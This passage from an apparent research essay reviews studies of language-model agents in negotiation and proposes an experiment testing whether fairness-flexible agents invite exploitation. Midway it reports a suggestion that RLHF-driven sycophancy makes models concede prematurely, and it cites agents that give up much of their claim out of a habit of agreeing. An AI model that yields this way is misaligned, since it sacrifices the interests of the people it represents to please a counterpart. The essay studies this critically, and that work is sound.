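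The bargaining rules probably explain much of the difference between the two studies. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had both sides name prices simultaneously over several rounds, so neither could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. A model that fails to exploit the other side's known limit in open-ended haggling may still exploit it when the rules let the model commit to a final offer.

People may also demand more from AI agents than from one another. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had participants divide 100 points with either another person or a GPT-based agent. Each pair could exchange up to three offers, and delay reduced the payoffs. Participants offered less to the agent than to a person. The researchers interpret this as weaker concern for fairness towards AI, so the result doesn't show that participants expected the agent to give in.

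### What training for profit changes

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to use its information advantage. They trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning to maximise its own share of the gains, while an untrained copy of the same model played the other side. Only the trained agent had access to the other side's limit.

A trained buyer lowered the average price by about 45% of the available gains. A trained seller raised it by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. With the more aggressive method, the average price exceeded the most the untrained buyer should have been willing to pay, so the buyer would have done better to walk away.

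One model then trained by playing both roles against itself. Prices moved in the seller's favour rather than settling on an even split, fewer negotiations ended in a deal, and in some conditions the two sides together lost up to 14% of the available gains.

These results fit the theory better than anything in the tests of untrained models. A buyer trained against a yielding seller learned to demand more, and when two agents had both trained for profit, their talks failed more often. But nobody trained the same buyer against a seller that refused to yield, so we don't know how much of the increase in its demands came from the seller's flexibility. The evidence also comes from one small model bargaining over groceries with its step-by-step reasoning switched off.

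### A habit of agreeing

A norm-adaptive agent yields only to demands that one of its own norms supports. An agent that concedes easily may instead have a general habit of agreeing, and yield because the other side is friendly, persistent or the first to name a number.

Much of the evidence suggests that language models bargain out of habit. In Cosentino and colleagues' study, the first price either side proposed predicted the final agreement much better than the agents' priorities did. In a simulated refund dispute in *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), agents prompted to be highly agreeable gave up more than 40% of their claim by the end, while disagreeable ones mostly gave up less than 10%.

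The language of a negotiation can also affect how readily agents agree. *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation* (2026) found that Gemini agents reached agreement 24.8 percentage points more often in Korean than in English. For Qwen3.7 Flash, the increase was 13.9 points, though the margin of error extended to no increase, and its sellers also conceded more in Korean. A builder who tested an agent only in English could badly misjudge how readily it would yield in other languages.

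*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) suggests that models may concede prematurely because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains them to produce responses that people rate highly. People tend to prefer agreeable responses, so this training can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it goes along with what the other person believes or wants. This explanation is plausible, but the negotiation studies described here did not test it by varying the training.

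When models do appeal to fairness, they may use a crude version of it. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) studied agents that shared resources while working on different projects. In 12.5% of rounds, both agents requested the same quantity of a resource, and almost half of those rounds ended in an inefficient outcome. Giving each agent the same quantity is closer to a convenient convention than to a judgement about how well each side does. It does not necessarily maximize the egalitarian welfare function, because one agent may need the resource much more than the other.

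Reaching agreement is therefore weak evidence of which norm an agent follows. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested models on 160 buying and selling tasks. Claude's agreements came close to full efficiency in 21.2% of tasks, but only 8.5% were both efficient and reasonably even. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.4 were 14.5% and 8.1%.

Some models instead rarely concede. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 played repeated Bach or Stravinsky. GPT-4 chose its own favourite in every round and never learned to take turns, which people usually do. *FAIRGAME* (2025) found that in the same game, Claude 3.5 coordinated almost perfectly by the final rounds, while Llama 3.1 405B mostly failed to. Prompts that made the agents selfish sharply reduced coordination.

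These models are all old now, but the contrast with the haggling studies suggests that conceding may depend more on conversation than on any stable tendency to compromise. A player in Bach or Stravinsky sees only the other side's moves. It receives no friendly message or reasonable-sounding offer that might prompt it to agree, so a model that concedes in conversation might not do so here.

Stubbornness can help a player in this game. *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026) simulated the game with much simpler agents. A player that stuck to its favourite option got its way against every agent that learned from experience, but two such players got nothing against each other.

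Strategic demanders can exploit an agent that habitually agrees, just as they can exploit a norm-adaptive agent, but only the norm-adaptive agent has norms that set a minimum on what it will accept. The losses in these studies are therefore poor estimates of the losses norm-adaptiveness would cause, and may well be too high.

### What a direct test would look like

No published experiment appears to vary the range of fairness norms that a language model accepts and then measure both how often bargaining breaks down and how much the model loses to opponents who choose their demands strategically. In 2021, Stastny and colleagues varied the norms of their learning agents but measured only how well the agents coordinated.

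The nearest experiment with language models is about traffic. Zhou, Chen and Li (2026), in *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, had two copies of Gemma3-12B divide road space, one on behalf of self-driving cars and the other on behalf of human drivers. They told each agent either to get as much road as possible or to seek a division that was fair to both sides. Across 1,080 negotiations, the agreement rates were:

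| | Human drivers' agent aggressive | Human drivers' agent fair |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-driving cars' agent aggressive** | 31% | 63% |
| **Self-driving cars' agent fair** | 85% | 99.6% |

One fair agent was enough to prevent many breakdowns. But Zhou and colleagues judged outcomes by agreement rate, so the table doesn't show how much road a fair agent gave up to an aggressive one. They also didn't define "fair", which could have meant equal shares, shares in proportion to the number of vehicles, or more space for human drivers because they react more slowly. Two copies of one model may have agreed so often because they interpreted the word the same way, and models from different developers might interpret it differently.

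The penalty for failing to agree was also fairly small. If the agents had no deal within five rounds, each received a share of the road in proportion to its number of vehicles, minus about a third for the delay. An aggressive agent therefore had less to lose from failed talks than in the asymmetric game.

*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) studies something closer to a dispute over principles. Two agents negotiate how a crowded hospital should allocate care, and each must justify its proposals on ethical grounds. In some pairings, one agent is biased towards certain demographic groups. That agent is adversarial, but it isn't a strategic demander in the sense used here, because its bias doesn't depend on whether the other agent will yield.

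A direct test of whether a model accepts several fairness norms or simply agrees to anything could add one more possible agreement, U, to the asymmetric game. U gives player 1 a payoff of 0.5 and player 2 a payoff of 2.5. No impartial welfare function can favour U, because swapping its payoffs gives (2.5, 0.5), which is worse for both players than (4, 1).

Researchers would instruct one version of player 1 to accept only B and another to accept B or S. A third would have no list of norms, only an agreeable personality. Each version would face a sincere egalitarian that always insists on S, and a strategic demander that maximises its own payoff. The demander would sometimes see player 1's instructions and sometimes not. If the theory is right, and a demander that hasn't seen the instructions expects player 1 to hold out for B, player 1's payoffs should be:

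| Player 1 | Sincere egalitarian | Strategic, hasn't seen the instructions | Strategic, has seen them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts only B | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Accepts B or S | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Agrees to anything | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |

The first column of payoffs measures robustness. The drop from the second column to the third measures exploitability, which is 0 for the inflexible agent, 2 for the norm-adaptive one and 3.5 for the one that agrees to anything. The last two agents would reach agreement every time, so deal rates alone could not distinguish them.

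The demander would have to bargain well. Untrained models often fail to use what they know about a counterpart, so a flexible agent might look safe only because its opponent bargained badly. A simple program that calculates the best reply would avoid this problem, as would a model trained for profit against each version of player 1. The trained model would also supply the comparison missing from Miceli-Barone and colleagues' experiment.

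Researchers would also need to check that the models followed their instructions, since a model told to accept only B may stop doing so after a few friendly messages. They should test each norm in both roles and pair models from different developers. If capable, well-informed demanders then demanded no more from the norm-adaptive agent than from the inflexible one, the argument that accepting more norms encourages harder demands would be much weaker for language models.
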